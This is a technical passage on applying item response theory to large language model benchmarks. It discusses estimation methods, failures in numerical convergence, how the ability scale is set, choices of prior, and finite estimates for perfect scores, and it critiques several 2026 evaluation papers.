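The standard free program for this method is mirt, a package for the R programming language. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, ran it on answers from 2,211 models to six benchmarks. It worked on the two smallest, with 541 and 756 items, but failed to converge on the other four, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items. It also failed on simulated data with 1,000 models and 2,000 or more items. Both sets of models were large by the standards of AI evaluation, so a shortage of models cannot be the main cause of these failures.

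Qu and colleagues blame items with nearly constant answers and pairs of items with nearly identical answers. That may be right for the real benchmarks, but it explains the simulated data poorly. The simulated items had moderate difficulties and discriminations between 0.5 and 1, so with 1,000 models almost every item would have many right and many wrong answers, and no two items would have nearly the same pattern.

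Arithmetic underflow is a more likely explanation. The probability of all of one model's answers is a product with one factor per item. In this simulation it would be around 10⁻²⁶⁰ for 1,000 items and 10⁻⁵³⁰ for 2,000. Double-precision arithmetic loses accuracy below about 10⁻³⁰⁸ and rounds much smaller numbers to zero, so a program that multiplies the factors directly would succeed with 1,000 items and fail with 2,000, which matches the results. Working with logarithms avoids the problem. If underflow is the cause, the failures are due to the software and are not evidence against marginal maximum likelihood. Bulut fitted a two-parameter model in mirt to 166 runs and 473 tasks without this problem.

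Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from priors on all the parameters. It then generates a long sequence of complete parameter sets, each a modification of the one before, so that plausible sets appear more often than implausible ones. The average over the sequence gives the estimates, and the spread gives their uncertainty, including the calibration error that the usual scoring formulas omit. For a separated item, a careful analyst would notice that the discriminations in the sequence cover a wide range, limited only by the prior.

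MCMC is slow because it must evaluate the response matrix repeatedly, and the MMLU-Pro matrix that Qu and colleagues used, with 2,211 models and 12,032 items, has about 26.6 million cells. It must also run until its samples no longer depend on the starting point, which takes longer when a change in one parameter can offset a change in another, as with difficulty and guessing.

### Variational inference

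Variational inference uses the same priors as MCMC but replaces the sampling with a search. Lalor and colleagues give each ability and difficulty its own normal distribution, then adjust the means and widths until the product of these distributions is as close as possible to the true posterior. The search can work on small batches of answers, so it can handle very large matrices. But a product of separate distributions cannot represent correlations between parameters, so the method often understates uncertainty, especially when parameters are hard to tell apart.

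The evidence for variational inference comes mostly from easy cases. Lalor and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to an existing set of human answers with both variational inference and marginal maximum likelihood. Between the two methods, difficulties typically differed by 0.158 and abilities by 0.154. This is good agreement, but a Rasch model doesn't estimate a separate discrimination for each item. Paquin and Jain also used variational inference, with 1,000 models per item, and argued that so many answers outweigh the prior. With 30 or 50 models per item, the prior has much more influence.

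Qu and colleagues, however, found that py-irt, a popular Python package for variational inference, was slower than the other methods and much less accurate at recovering discriminations and difficulties from simulated two-parameter data. They therefore left it out of their tests on real benchmarks. This is weak evidence against variational inference in general, because some of the poor accuracy may have come from stopping too early. Qu and colleagues used the package's default settings with a limit of 1,000 passes through the data, while Dhar and colleagues, who checked when the fit stabilised, gave it 2,000 passes for a simpler Rasch model.

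### The pseudo-Siamese network

Zhou and colleagues proposed the neural estimator that Jiang and colleagues tested. It is called pseudo-Siamese because it consists of two separate networks with similar layouts. One takes a model's identity and outputs its ability, and the other takes an item's identity and outputs its difficulty, discrimination, lower asymptote and upper asymptote. The four-parameter formula converts these numbers into the probability of a correct answer, and training adjusts both networks to make the observed answers as probable as possible.

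The networks receive only an arbitrary label for each item and model, with no information about the item's text or the model's design. The method is therefore close to joint maximum likelihood but searches for the maximum differently. Zhou and colleagues rightly count it as an advantage that the method does not assume normally distributed abilities, but joint maximum likelihood does not assume this either. The method also does not remove separation. A separated item still has no best discrimination, and the estimate stays finite because training stops after a fixed number of passes and a mild penalty discourages large weights. Longer training would probably give steeper curves.

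Zhou and colleagues trained each method on 60% of the answers and used it to predict a held-out 20%. They also estimated the abilities of the 12 models from two separate sets of answers and compared the rankings.

| Method | Correct predictions | Rank correlation between the two sets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 72.1% | 0.97 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 70.7% | 0.97 |
| Variational inference | 72.0% | 0.91 |
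| Deep-IRT, an earlier neural method | 79.7% | 0.97 |
| Pseudo-Siamese network | 80.0% | 1.00 |

The gain in prediction over the traditional methods is substantial, but it is less clear that better item parameters produced it. Deep-IRT has only one parameter per item and did almost as well, so three additional parameters cannot explain much of the gain. More likely, the neural methods overfit less. With 60% of the answers from 12 models, each item had about seven answers for estimating four parameters, and a method that fits those seven closely will predict the others badly.

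A correlation of 0.97 means that the rankings differ in the order of only one of the 66 pairs formed by the twelve models. Nearly any method would order 32 of those pairs correctly, because each matches a strong model with a weak one.

Zhou and colleagues also fitted the network to random subsets of the items and found that the results correlated highly with those from the full fit. They took this as evidence of stability.

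| Share of items used | Difficulty | Discrimination | Lower asymptote | Upper asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

These correlations should have been close to 1, because each remaining item had the same 12 answers in both fits and every subset kept thousands of items, which is plenty for estimating 12 abilities. Instead, the correlation for discrimination was as low as 0.74, and the one for difficulty fell from 0.90 to 0.74 and then rose to 0.95 as the subset grew. Some of the estimates must depend on chance features of the training, such as the starting weights. Fitting the network to different groups of models would be a harder and more relevant test, because there are only 12 models.

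The uncertainty affects some of the paper's conclusions about benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues report that item difficulties rarely exceed 1.0, while the best models have abilities above 3.0, and they conclude that even the hardest questions are far too easy for those models. But a four-parameter curve can fit an item that strong models often fail with either a high difficulty, or a moderate difficulty and an upper asymptote well below 1. TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, two of the benchmarks with the highest average difficulty, also have the lowest average upper asymptotes, which the researchers attribute to flawed questions. Twelve answers are too few to tell a hard question from a flawed one, so some difficulty estimates may be too low because the fit lowered the upper asymptote instead.

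### Checking a calibration by simulation

Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found that item parameters are poorly recovered with 30 test takers, and that they advise analysts to check recovery by simulating from their own fitted model. The 2026 paper *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* describes the steps. The analyst treats the fitted parameters as true, calculates every model's chance of success on every item, and draws a new matrix of right and wrong answers from those chances. The analyst then fits the new matrix with the same procedure, puts both sets of parameters on a common scale, and measures how closely they agree. The analyst repeats these steps several times.

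Bulut ran a similar test on simulated leaderboards with 200 or 500 tasks and about 27 to 54 runs. The estimated difficulties correlated at .96 with the true ones. This is compatible with the warning about 30 test takers, because Bulut's model has no discriminations to estimate and the simulated tasks varied widely in difficulty. When difficulties are spread over several logits, an error of 0.4 logits in each one hardly lowers the correlation, though it could still affect the choice between two tasks of similar difficulty.

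Most such simulations, including those by Bulut, by Qu and colleagues, and by Takayama and Shimizu, also assume that abilities follow a normal distribution. They show how an estimator performs on a single, well-filled range of ability, but not how it would handle two clusters with a gap between them. The grading paper keeps the gap by simulating with the actual fitted abilities.

Even then, the check can miss separation. In the example with two clusters at −3 and +3, an item whose true discrimination is 1 can separate the clusters by chance. If the software caps discrimination at 10, the item's estimate will be 10. In the simulated data, an item with a discrimination of 10 separates the clusters almost every time, so the second fit also gives 10. The check then indicates perfect recovery, although the estimate is ten times too high. Counting the items at or near the cap would reveal the problem,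 as would a split-half test with different models.

### Why rankings can survive

Errors in item parameters do not always change the ranking of AI models. When all the AI models answer the same items, the Rasch model ranks them by raw score and the two-parameter model ranks them by score weighted by item discrimination, so only errors in discrimination can change the ranking. Errors in difficulty can also change it when the AI models answer different items or when the item curves include a guessing parameter.

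Errors in discrimination tend to average out over many items. Suppose model A passes 60 items that model B fails, and B passes 30 that A fails. All other items add the same amount to both scores. Suppose also that every item should have the same weight, but the estimated discriminations used as weights vary randomly around it, with a standard deviation as large as the average weight. The chance that B scores higher than A is then less than 0.1%. If the counts are 35 and 30 instead, the chance is 27%. Poorly estimated discriminations are therefore unlikely to change the order of models that are far apart, but can easily change the order of models that are close together, which may be most of the models at the top of a leaderboard.

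Real data support the first half of this. Bulut's ability estimates from the Rasch and two-parameter models correlate at .995 across the 166 runs. The two-parameter model fits the answers better, even after the BIC's penalty for the extra parameters, so the discriminations probably differ, but the differences have little effect on the runs' estimated abilities.

The two-parameter model fits the answers better, even after the BIC penalty for its extra parameters, so discrimination probably differs between items. But these differences barely change the runs' ability estimates.

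In simulations by Qu and colleagues, adding items to a fixed set of models made the ability estimates more accurate but did little for the item parameters. Adding models to a fixed set of items mainly improved the item parameter estimates. Most AI benchmarks resemble the first case because they have many items and few models.

The simulation by Jiang and colleagues shows that rankings are not always reliable. One reason may be that a few very steep items can dominate the weighted score. If 25 items out of 1,000 have an estimated discrimination of 20 and the rest have 1, the scores are about as precise as if they came from 198 equally weighted items. Within the calibration pool, separation limits the harm, because the strong models all pass the steepest items, so those items cannot change the order of the strong models. But if a new model fails one of the 25, perhaps because of a formatting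 error, its score drops by as much as if it had failed twenty ordinary items.

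## The assumed ability distribution and what the scale's units mean

Even unlimited data would not tell us where the ability scale has its zero or how long one unit is. In the two-parameter model, ability affects the answers only through the product a(θ − b). We can subtract any number μ from every ability and difficulty, divide the results by any positive number σ, and multiply every discrimination by σ:

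θ* = (θ − μ)/σ, b* = (b − μ)/σ, a* = aσ

The product a*(θ* − b*) then equals a(θ − b), so each model's chance of success on each item is unchanged, and the two versions fit any set of answers equally well.

Analysts set the scale's zero point and unit by convention, usually by giving the calibration sample a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The items can also define the scale. In their simulations, Takayama and Shimizu set the scale with a reference group of models when they study abilities, but when they study items they fix the average log discrimination and the average intercept (the log odds of success at an ability of 0).

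If the gap between models A and B is twice the gap between B and C, it stays twice as large whatever origin and unit we choose. But this comparison depends on using the logistic curve. If we replace every ability θ and difficulty b by its exponential, the Rasch formula becomes e^θ / (e^θ + e^b), which fits the data equally well, and equal gaps on the original scale become equal ratios on the new one.

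The order of the items' intercepts can change when the zero of the ability scale moves. Qu and colleagues state a theorem that all solutions with the same fitted probabilities rank the abilities, the discriminations and the intercepts in the same order, but this is wrong for the intercepts. Suppose one item has a discrimination of 1 and an intercept of 0, and another has a discrimination of 2 and an intercept of −0.5. Judged by intercept, the first item looks easier. If we move the zero up by one unit, the intercepts become 1 and 1.5, and the second item looks easier. A ranking of items by intercept therefore depends on where the average model is, while a ranking by difficulty, b, does not.

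### How adding models changes the numbers

Suppose an evaluator calibrates a benchmark on 40 models with a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator then adds ten models near chance, at −3.16, and ten near-perfect ones, at 3.16. The mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is now 2, so the evaluator divides every ability by 2 to restore the conventional standard deviation of 1.

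| | 40 models | 60 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of model A | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Ability of model B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Discrimination of an item | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Difficulty of the item | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A's chance of success | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B's chance of success | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The gap between A and B has halved, although neither model has changed and their chances of success are the same. Every item now looks twice as discriminating, and its peak information has quadrupled. Standard errors have also halved, so the evidence that A is better than B is as strong as it was.

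Doubling the size of the unit changes the effect of any rule that refers to a fixed number of units. An adaptive test that stops at a standard error of 0.1 would now stop at what used to be 0.2, which takes about a quarter as many items. The test would seem more efficient only because it was less precise.

If the evaluator had instead added 20 strong models, all at 3, the new mean would be 1 on the old scale and the standard deviation would be 1.63. On the new scale, model A would fall from 1 to 0, and model B from 0 to −0.61. On a leaderboard that recalibrates after each wave of releases, old models can therefore seem to get worse even though their answers haven't changed.

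The position of zero also affects which items an evaluator keeps. Dhar and colleagues select the half of the items most informative at an ability of 0. To test how much this choice matters, they repeated the selection at −1 and 1. For the two-parameter model on MGSM, the halves chosen at −1 and 1 typically shared only about 38% of their items, fewer than the 50% expected from two random halves. Moving the pool's average by a unit or two could therefore produce a very different short test.

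Units can differ between subjects even when the same models take every test. Takayama and Shimizu calibrated each MMLU subject separately and gave the reference models a standard deviation of 1 in each. The mean discrimination was 1.933 in high school government and politics and 0.158 in high school mathematics. With their scaling factor of 1.702, one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on an item of average discrimination by about 27 in government and 1.3 in mathematics. The mathematics items may separate models poorly, or the models may differ little in mathematics. The answers determine only the product of discrimination and spread, so they cannot show which explanation is correct. Takayama and Shimizu rightly warn against comparing abilities across subjects.

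The make-up of the pool also affects reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences rather than measurement error. Lee (2026), in *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data*, uses the index

vA / (1 + vA)

where v is the variance of ability in the population and A is the average test information. Lee points out that the index can change without any change to the items. Take 20 Rasch items with a difficulty of 0. If half the models are at −1 and half at 1, the index is 0.80 and each model's standard error is 0.50. If the two groups are at −2 and 2, the index rises to 0.89, although the standard error rises to 0.69. A benchmark can thus have high reliability because it includes very weak and very strong models, and still measure each of them poorly.

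### Priors on discrimination

Rescaling causes a problem for the priors that stabilise discrimination estimates when there are few models. A typical prior from human testing is log-normal, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. Its central 95% runs from 0.38 to 2.66, which is reasonable when the unit is the standard deviation of a school year group. In Bulut's SWE-bench data, the standard deviation was about 1.8 logits. If we rescale those runs to a standard deviation of 1, a Rasch item has a discrimination of 1.8, and 88% of the prior's probability lies below that value.

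The prior's pull on discrimination can be large. For example, an item with a difficulty of 0 might have a discrimination of 1 on the scale of the original 40 models, and therefore 2 on the scale of all 60. If we know the abilities and the answers follow the true curve as closely as possible, the prior leaves the estimate at 1 on the original scale, where it is centred on the right value, but pulls it from 2 to about 1.7 on the new scale. The same prior, item and answers give different curves because using this prior treats a standard deviation of AI models as if it were a standard deviation of people. Steeper items are further from the prior's centre, and in a model pool with little spread, the prior would instead make the estimates too high.

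Adding items does not solve this, because each item still has only one answer per model. Dhar and colleagues give evidence of how strongly priors can affect estimates with about 100 models. Variational inference pushed the discriminations in their two-parameter fits towards zero, and the results had an average rank correlation of only 0.13 with those from maximum a posteriori estimation. The researchers attribute this to the prior dominating the variational fit.

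The prior also influenced their preferred method. When they halved the pool for MGSM from 102 models to 51, the standard deviation of the estimated discriminations fell from 0.578 to 0.445. Noise alone would have spread the estimates out more in the smaller pool, so the fall suggests that the prior was pulling them together. The order of the items was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.61 between the two halves of the pool.

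### How a wrong normal curve affects the estimates

The choice of mean and standard deviation is harmless in itself, but marginal maximum likelihood usually also assumes that the distribution is normal. This assumption affects the likelihood of each model's answers:

L = ∫ P(answers | θ) g(θ) dθ

where g is the latent distribution. If g is wrong, the E-step assigns models to the wrong abilities and the M-step fits the item curves to those assignments. The normal curve often enters again in scoring. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, calibrate by marginal maximum likelihood and then take the peak of each model's posterior under a standard normal prior.

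Suppose half of the models are at −1 and half at 1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A model gets three right on the earlier five-item Rasch test, with difficulties from −2 to 2. Under the true distribution, there is a 73% chance that it belongs to the stronger group. Assuming a normal distribution instead puts nearly half of the probability between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no models. The M-step then fits the items partly to abilities that no model has.

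Population summaries can be wrong too. A standard normal curve implies that 38% of models lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and that 2.3% lie above 2. In the two-group example, both figures should be zero.

Lee compared fits with normal and flexible distributions for 496 of the human data sets described earlier to see how much the assumption matters in practice. Item locations typically differed by 0.27 standard deviations of ability, and people's scores by 0.09. In the median data set, 4.8% of people were on different sides of a cut-off one standard deviation from the mean in the two fits. These differences don't show which fit is better.

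When Lee changed the distribution but kept the item parameters fixed, reliability hardly changed (the median change was 0.002). When Lee refitted the items as well, the median change was 0.025, and reliability changed by more than 0.05 in 27.2% of the data sets. A good reliability figure is therefore weak evidence that the distribution is right. Lee also cites a 2008 simulation study by Sass and colleagues in which non-normal distributions increased the error in ability estimates but left item parameters about as precise.

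### When thousands of items outweigh the prior

When a benchmark has thousands of items, the assumed distribution hardly matters for most models. A standard normal prior moves the estimate for a model at ability θ towards zero by roughly θ/(I + 1), where I is the test information. If MMLU-Pro's 12,032 items contribute an average of 0.1 each to I, the estimate for a model at θ = 2 moves by less than 0.002.

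The same argument applies to much of the calibration. When the answers determine each ability almost exactly, the shape of g has little effect on where the E-step places the models. Assuming a normal curve then does little more than set the scale, because the likelihood is highest when the abilities have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, whatever the shape of their distribution.

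The argument fails at the ends of the scale, where even a very long test may provide little information. The table shows estimates from 1,000 Rasch items of difficulty 0, using maximum likelihood and two normal priors with different standard deviations.

| Items right out of 1,000 | Maximum likelihood | Prior SD of 1 logit | Prior SD of 2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 800 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
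| 990 | 4.60 | 4.24 | 4.49 |
| 999 | 6.91 | 5.09 | 5.99 |
| 1,000 | Infinity | 5.25 | 6.43 |

The choice between the two priors makes no practical difference at 800 right answers, but it changes the estimate by 0.90 at 999. For a perfect score, the estimate depends on the number of items and the assumed tail of the distribution. The choice of prior also matters at the bottom of a multiple-choice test. A model with 250 right answers on 1,000 four-option items, all with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, gets an estimate of −3.32 with the narrower prior and −3.96 with the wider one.

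The prior affects ability estimates more on short versions of a benchmark than on the full version. If an adaptive test uses 50 items with an average information of 0.2 each, a standard normal prior pulls an ability estimate of 2 toward 0 by about 0.18. That could reverse the order of two models with similar ability if they answered different items and one set of items was more informative than the other.

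Very long tests can also cause numerical problems. With 12,032 items and the same average information of 0.1 per item, a model's standard error is about 0.03. A grid of twenty abilities from −4 to 4 has gaps of 0.42, so the calibration treats nearly every model as if its ability were exactly at a grid point. A finer grid or one that adapts to each model avoids this but requires more computation.

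### Estimating the distribution from the data

Instead of assuming a normal curve, we can estimate the ability distribution along with the items. Robert Mislevy formally set out this approach in 1984. A simple version, the empirical histogram, starts with a weight for each ability on a grid. After each E-step, the algorithm replaces these weights with the average of the models' posterior weights, then restores the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Later methods replaced the histogram with smooth curves, including splines, Ramsay curves and Davidian curves. A Davidian curve is a normal curve multiplied by a squared polynomial.

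Lee tested two of these methods on simulated groups of 5,000. For two-peaked populations and 20 items, the histogram estimated the largest gap from the normal curve to within 0.004 on average. Davidian curves underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.05, or by almost 0.10 when Lee allowed only simpler polynomials. When the population was normal, the histogram showed a false gap of about 0.01, while the Davidian curves showed almost none. A more flexible method thus captures clusters better but also fits more noise, and there would be much more noise with 48 models than with 5,000.

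Lee notes that answers to a finite set of items can never fully determine an unrestricted distribution, however large the sample. For right-or-wrong data, Lee also used the Rasch model instead of estimating discriminations, because a short test may not support estimating both the discriminations and an unrestricted distribution. Long AI benchmarks reduce this problem. But once each model has a precise ability estimate, the histogram of abilities is little more than a list of the models tested. It may describe those models well without being a reliable guide to others.

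### Mixtures and separate groups

A mixture assumes that the population has several groups, each with its own normal curve. Once we have fixed the scale, a two-group mixture has only three more parameters than a single curve, so it is more practical for a small pool than a histogram with over a hundred weights. The mixture also improves the scoring of weak models, because the ability estimate for a model that probably belongs to the weak group shrinks towards that group's mean instead of the overall mean.

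When a mixture is fitted to a few dozen AI models, one unusual model can look like a separate group. Lee also warns that dependence between items or a badly chosen item model can produce two peaks even when there is one population. For example, a weak group may appear among AI models tested on multiple-choice questions because a two-parameter item model doesn't account for guessing.

Alternatively, the analyst can define the groups in advance, such as models released before and after a given date. One group gets a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fit estimates the mean and standard deviation of the other. This is better than treating two generations as one normal population, but it requires items to have the same parameters in both groups. Paquin and Jain's comparison of early and newer models on MMLU suggests that this holds only partly. If some items have become easier for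 reasons other than ability, such as leaked answers, the change may appear as a rise in ability. Estimates of the mean are also imprecise for small groups, especially when the models are variants of a few base models.

### Conditional likelihood for the Rasch model

Conditional maximum likelihood needs no assumed ability distribution because it compares models with equal total scores. It also makes the unit less arbitrary. Every item has a discrimination of 1, so a one-unit gap in ability always multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whichever models are in the pool. Only the zero point still has to be chosen, and it is usually set at the average difficulty of the items.

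The drawback is that the Rasch model assumes all items discriminate equally, and the safety benchmarks gave mixed evidence on this. The assumption matters little for ranking AI models that answered every item, since rankings under the Rasch and two-parameter models tend to agree, but it matters more for choosing the most informative items.

A logit can also represent different amounts of skill on different benchmarks. If every item in one benchmark separates models twice as sharply as every item in another, a Rasch model can still fit each benchmark well. But the same difference in skill will span twice as many logits on the first benchmark as on the second.

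Defining the unit through the items, for instance by fixing their average log discrimination, can give the two-parameter model some of the same stability. Adding AI models then leaves the scale roughly unchanged, which suits AI benchmarks because the items usually stay the same while the models change. However, this average depends on the discriminations, which are the least reliable estimates in a small pool. In Takayama and Shimizu's fit, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items had a discrimination of exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the analyst would have to drop these items before averaging, and the choice of which items to drop would affect the unit.

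### Treating abilities as fixed quantities

Joint maximum likelihood and related methods treat each ability as an unknown constant instead of a draw from a population. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, partly to avoid assuming a normal distribution. They analysed 4,272 models on 13,232 MMLU items in 56 subjects and estimated a separate ability for each model in each subject.

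Without a population distribution, there is no covariance matrix to describe how abilities in different subjects are related. Xie and colleagues therefore treat all the models' abilities in a subject as one vector. They define general ability as the vector whose direction is closest, on average, to those of the 56 subject vectors. The fit includes a penalty that pulls the subject vectors towards the general one, so ability estimates in a subject with few items also draw on data from the other subjects.

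The benefit of pooling subjects depends on the number of models. In their theory, the error for a subject analysed alone shrinks with the square root of the number of models or the number of items in that subject, whichever is smaller. Pooling replaces the number of items in the subject with the total across all subjects, but adds some bias if the subjects differ. With 4,272 models and a median of 173 items per subject, pooling can help a great deal. With 48 models, every MMLU subject has more items than there are models, so the smaller number would be 48 with or without pooling, and under the theory the error would not shrink any faster.

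Fixed abilities do not solve the problem of perfect scores either. Xie and colleagues require every ability to lie between −4 and 4, and without the penalty, a model that answered everything right in a subject would tend to move to the upper limit. They report that the results are not sensitive to the limit. This may be true of the overall fit, but an estimate at the limit would change if the limit changed.

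The method makes no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but Xie and colleagues still set the mean ability in each subject to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 across the models in the sample. So adding a group of very weak models changes their scale in the same way as in the earlier example.

### Whether "all models" is a population

The mean and standard deviation of a calibration sample describe that sample exactly, but they may not describe a wider population of models, because the sample depends on how many versions developers publish and which ones evaluators test.

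Xie and colleagues have one of the largest collections of models, but only about 2% came from the official accounts of major developers such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. The rest were community variants, many fine-tuned or merged from a small set of base models. Half of the models with detailed records were in the 7-billion-parameter class. An ability of 0 on this scale is therefore close to the ability of a typical small community model on an archived leaderboard.

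Other studies average over quite different sets of models. Dhar and colleagues took the highest-ranked instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which excludes the weakest models and the largest ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 chat models available through one commercial service, and 36 of them were Qwen models from Alibaba. In each study, an ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average, but the average and the standard deviation differ across the three studies.

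Near-copies of a model can distort the unit. Suppose a pool has 20 distinct models with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone uploads 80 variants of a base model that all have an ability of 0. The standard deviation falls to 0.45, so a model that was at 1 moves to 2.24. Counting each base model once would prevent this, but then someone has to decide how much further training turns a variant into a new model.

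One could define the population more carefully, for example as every model released in a given year by a specified list of developers, or as all models weighted by how many people use them. The average would then mean something, though the two definitions could give very different averages.

Most comparisons don't require a population. An evaluator can name the models that define the scale's zero and unit, keep the item parameters fixed when scoring later models, and convert abilities into expected success rates on a named set of items. When the pool in the example grew from 40 to 60 models, A was no longer one standard deviation better than B, but A still solved the item 62% of the time and B 38%.

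## Statistical corrections: priors, bias reduction, bounded scales and richer responses

Priors, weighted likelihood and bounded scales can each give a finite ability estimate to a model with a perfect score, but the estimates can differ greatly.

### Priors on ability

Suppose a model answers all 100 items correctly on a Rasch test where every item has a difficulty of 0. The answers push the estimate up without limit, while a normal prior centred at 0 pulls it down. If the prior has a standard deviation of σ, the two forces balance at the posterior mode, where

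100(1 − P) = θ/σ².

The left side is the expected number of errors at ability θ. With σ = 1 the mode is 3.36, and with σ = 3 it is 5.16. The answers are the same in both cases, so the difference of 1.80 is due to the prior alone.

| Items right out of 100 | Maximum likelihood | Normal prior, SD 1 | Normal prior, SD 3 | Weighted likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
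| 90 | 2.20 | 1.99 | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| 98 | 3.89 | 2.95 | 3.70 | 3.67 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 3.14 | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| 100 | Infinity | 3.36 | 5.16 | 5.30 |

The narrower prior also compresses the top of the scale, where scores of 98 and 100 are 0.41 apart, compared with 1.46 under the wider prior.

The choice of prior matters most when someone uses an easy test to predict performance on harder tasks. On the original items, abilities of 3.36 and 5.16 correspond to success rates of 96.6% and 99.4%, which are nearly the same for most purposes. On an item with a difficulty of 4, they correspond to 35% and 76%.

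A standard normal prior is a common default. In the two-parameter model it mainly sets the unit of the ability scale, but the Rasch model's unit is already fixed, so a standard deviation of 1 is an assumption about how widely models differ. *Messier* (2026), which compares AI agents across benchmarks, fits a Rasch model with standard normal priors on both ability and difficulty. In a pool as varied as Bulut's SWE-bench runs, this prior would pull the estimates for extreme agents too strongly towards the middle. Estimating the standard deviation from the pool would help, but the shape of the prior's tail would still be an assumption.

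In human testing, the size of the population gives some guidance about how extreme scores are likely to be. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* (2020), which concerns a questionnaire on work disability, notes that only about one person in 16,000 should score more than four standard deviations from the mean. Even among 1.7 million respondents, one would not expect a score more than five standard deviations away. No comparable argument applies to a new AI model, because its developer may have built it specifically to outperform all earlier models.

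A prior can also reflect that some models are related. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tested 13 models from four developers on 84 programming tasks in a game engine. Its prior gives each model a component shared with the developer's other models and a component of its own. About 79% of the variance in ability lay between developers. A refit without the shared component gave 76%, so the prior did not create this pattern. This prior is more realistic than treating the models as independent, but four developers are too few to estimate well how much a developer's next model will resemble its last. The prior would also pull the ability estimate for an unusually good new model towards those of the developer's weaker models.

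In *OpenGameEval*'s prior sensitivity analysis, the scale depended on the prior but the orderings did not, so the researchers interpret only the rankings of tasks by difficulty and discrimination. This restriction is sensible, but a stable ranking does not show that the prior is harmless. When all models take the same Rasch test, any prior applied equally to all of them keeps their ability estimates in the same order as their raw scores, however much it changes the gaps between those estimates.

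### Weighted likelihood

Thomas Warm proposed weighted likelihood estimation in 1989 to correct a bias in maximum likelihood, which tends to place strong test takers too high and weak ones too low. For a model with a true ability of 3 on the 100-item test, the finite maximum likelihood estimates are on average 0.10 too high. Warm's method removes the leading part of this bias and gives finite estimates for perfect scores.

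For the Rasch and two-parameter models, the method multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the test information and finds the ability that maximizes the product. With R right answers on the 100 identical items, the likelihood is proportional to

P^R (1 − P)^(100 − R)

and the information is 100P(1 − P). Multiplying the likelihood by the square root of the information gives, apart from a constant,

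P^(R + ½) (1 − P)^(100 − R + ½).

This is the likelihood for R + ½ right answers and 100 − R + ½ wrong ones, so the correction amounts to adding half a success and half a failure. The estimate is

θ = log((R + ½) / (100 − R + ½))

which gives log(100.5/0.5) = 5.30 for 100 right answers and log(99.5/1.5) = 4.19 for 99.

When the true ability is 3, the average estimate is within 0.01 of the truth. The correction works less well when errors are rare. A model with an ability of 5 gets an average estimate of 4.67, and a model with an ability of 7 gets 5.20, because no score can produce an estimate above 5.30.

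That ceiling rises with the length of the test. A perfect score gives 3.04 on ten such items, 5.30 on 100 and 7.60 on 1,000. The estimate should rise, because a longer perfect run is stronger evidence of high ability, but the exact values come from the half failure that the method adds. In weighted likelihood, the square root of the information acts as a prior, although the method is often attractive because the analyst does not have to pick one. The shape of this prior depends on the items, so two tests of the same skill imply different priors.

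The method also gives finite estimates for scores at chance level, although the three-parameter model needs a different weight. On the earlier test of 100 four-option items with a = 1 and b = 0, a score of 25 gives an estimate of −3.14. Normal priors with standard deviations of 1 and 3 give −2.22 and −3.27 for the same score. The estimated ability of a model that guesses at random can therefore differ by about one unit depending on the correction.

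### Bounded ability scales

Another way to avoid infinite abilities is to use a scale that ends at 0 and 1. Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, put both ability θ and difficulty δ on such a scale. Their model gives the expected response as

P = 1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^a ((1 − θ)/θ)^a).

A response here can be any fraction between 0 and 1, such as the probability a classifier assigns to the correct class. The model assumes that the response follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1.

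The curves look different from the usual ones, but taking the log odds of P gives

a(log(θ/(1 − θ)) − log(δ/(1 − δ))).

This is the two-parameter model with ability and difficulty relabelled. A bounded ability of 0.99 corresponds to 4.6 on the usual scale, 0.999 corresponds to 6.9, and 1 corresponds to infinity. With ordinary right-or-wrong answers, a perfect score still pushes the maximum likelihood estimate to the end of the scale, which is now 1 instead of infinity.

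Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues report that β³-IRT predicted students' answers better than a two-parameter model in all 33 courses they tested, and they credit its more flexible curves. The relabelling makes this explanation unlikely, because they trained both models to minimize the error of the expected response, and both can produce exactly the same expected responses. The training is a more likely cause. They drew abilities for β³-IRT from distributions based on each student's right and wrong answers, but used a standard normal distribution for the two-parameter model. When predicting students' average responses, the two-parameter model did worse in 26 of the 33 courses than a constant prediction of 50% would have.

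*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) describes a different bounded model. The model shifts and stretches each logistic curve so that, without guessing, the chance of success is exactly 0 at an ability of 0 and exactly 1 at an ability of 1. These two abilities represent complete ignorance and complete mastery of a defined set of tasks. The model is a relabelling of the usual one only when all items have the same slope, so when slopes differ it could in principle measure ability better.

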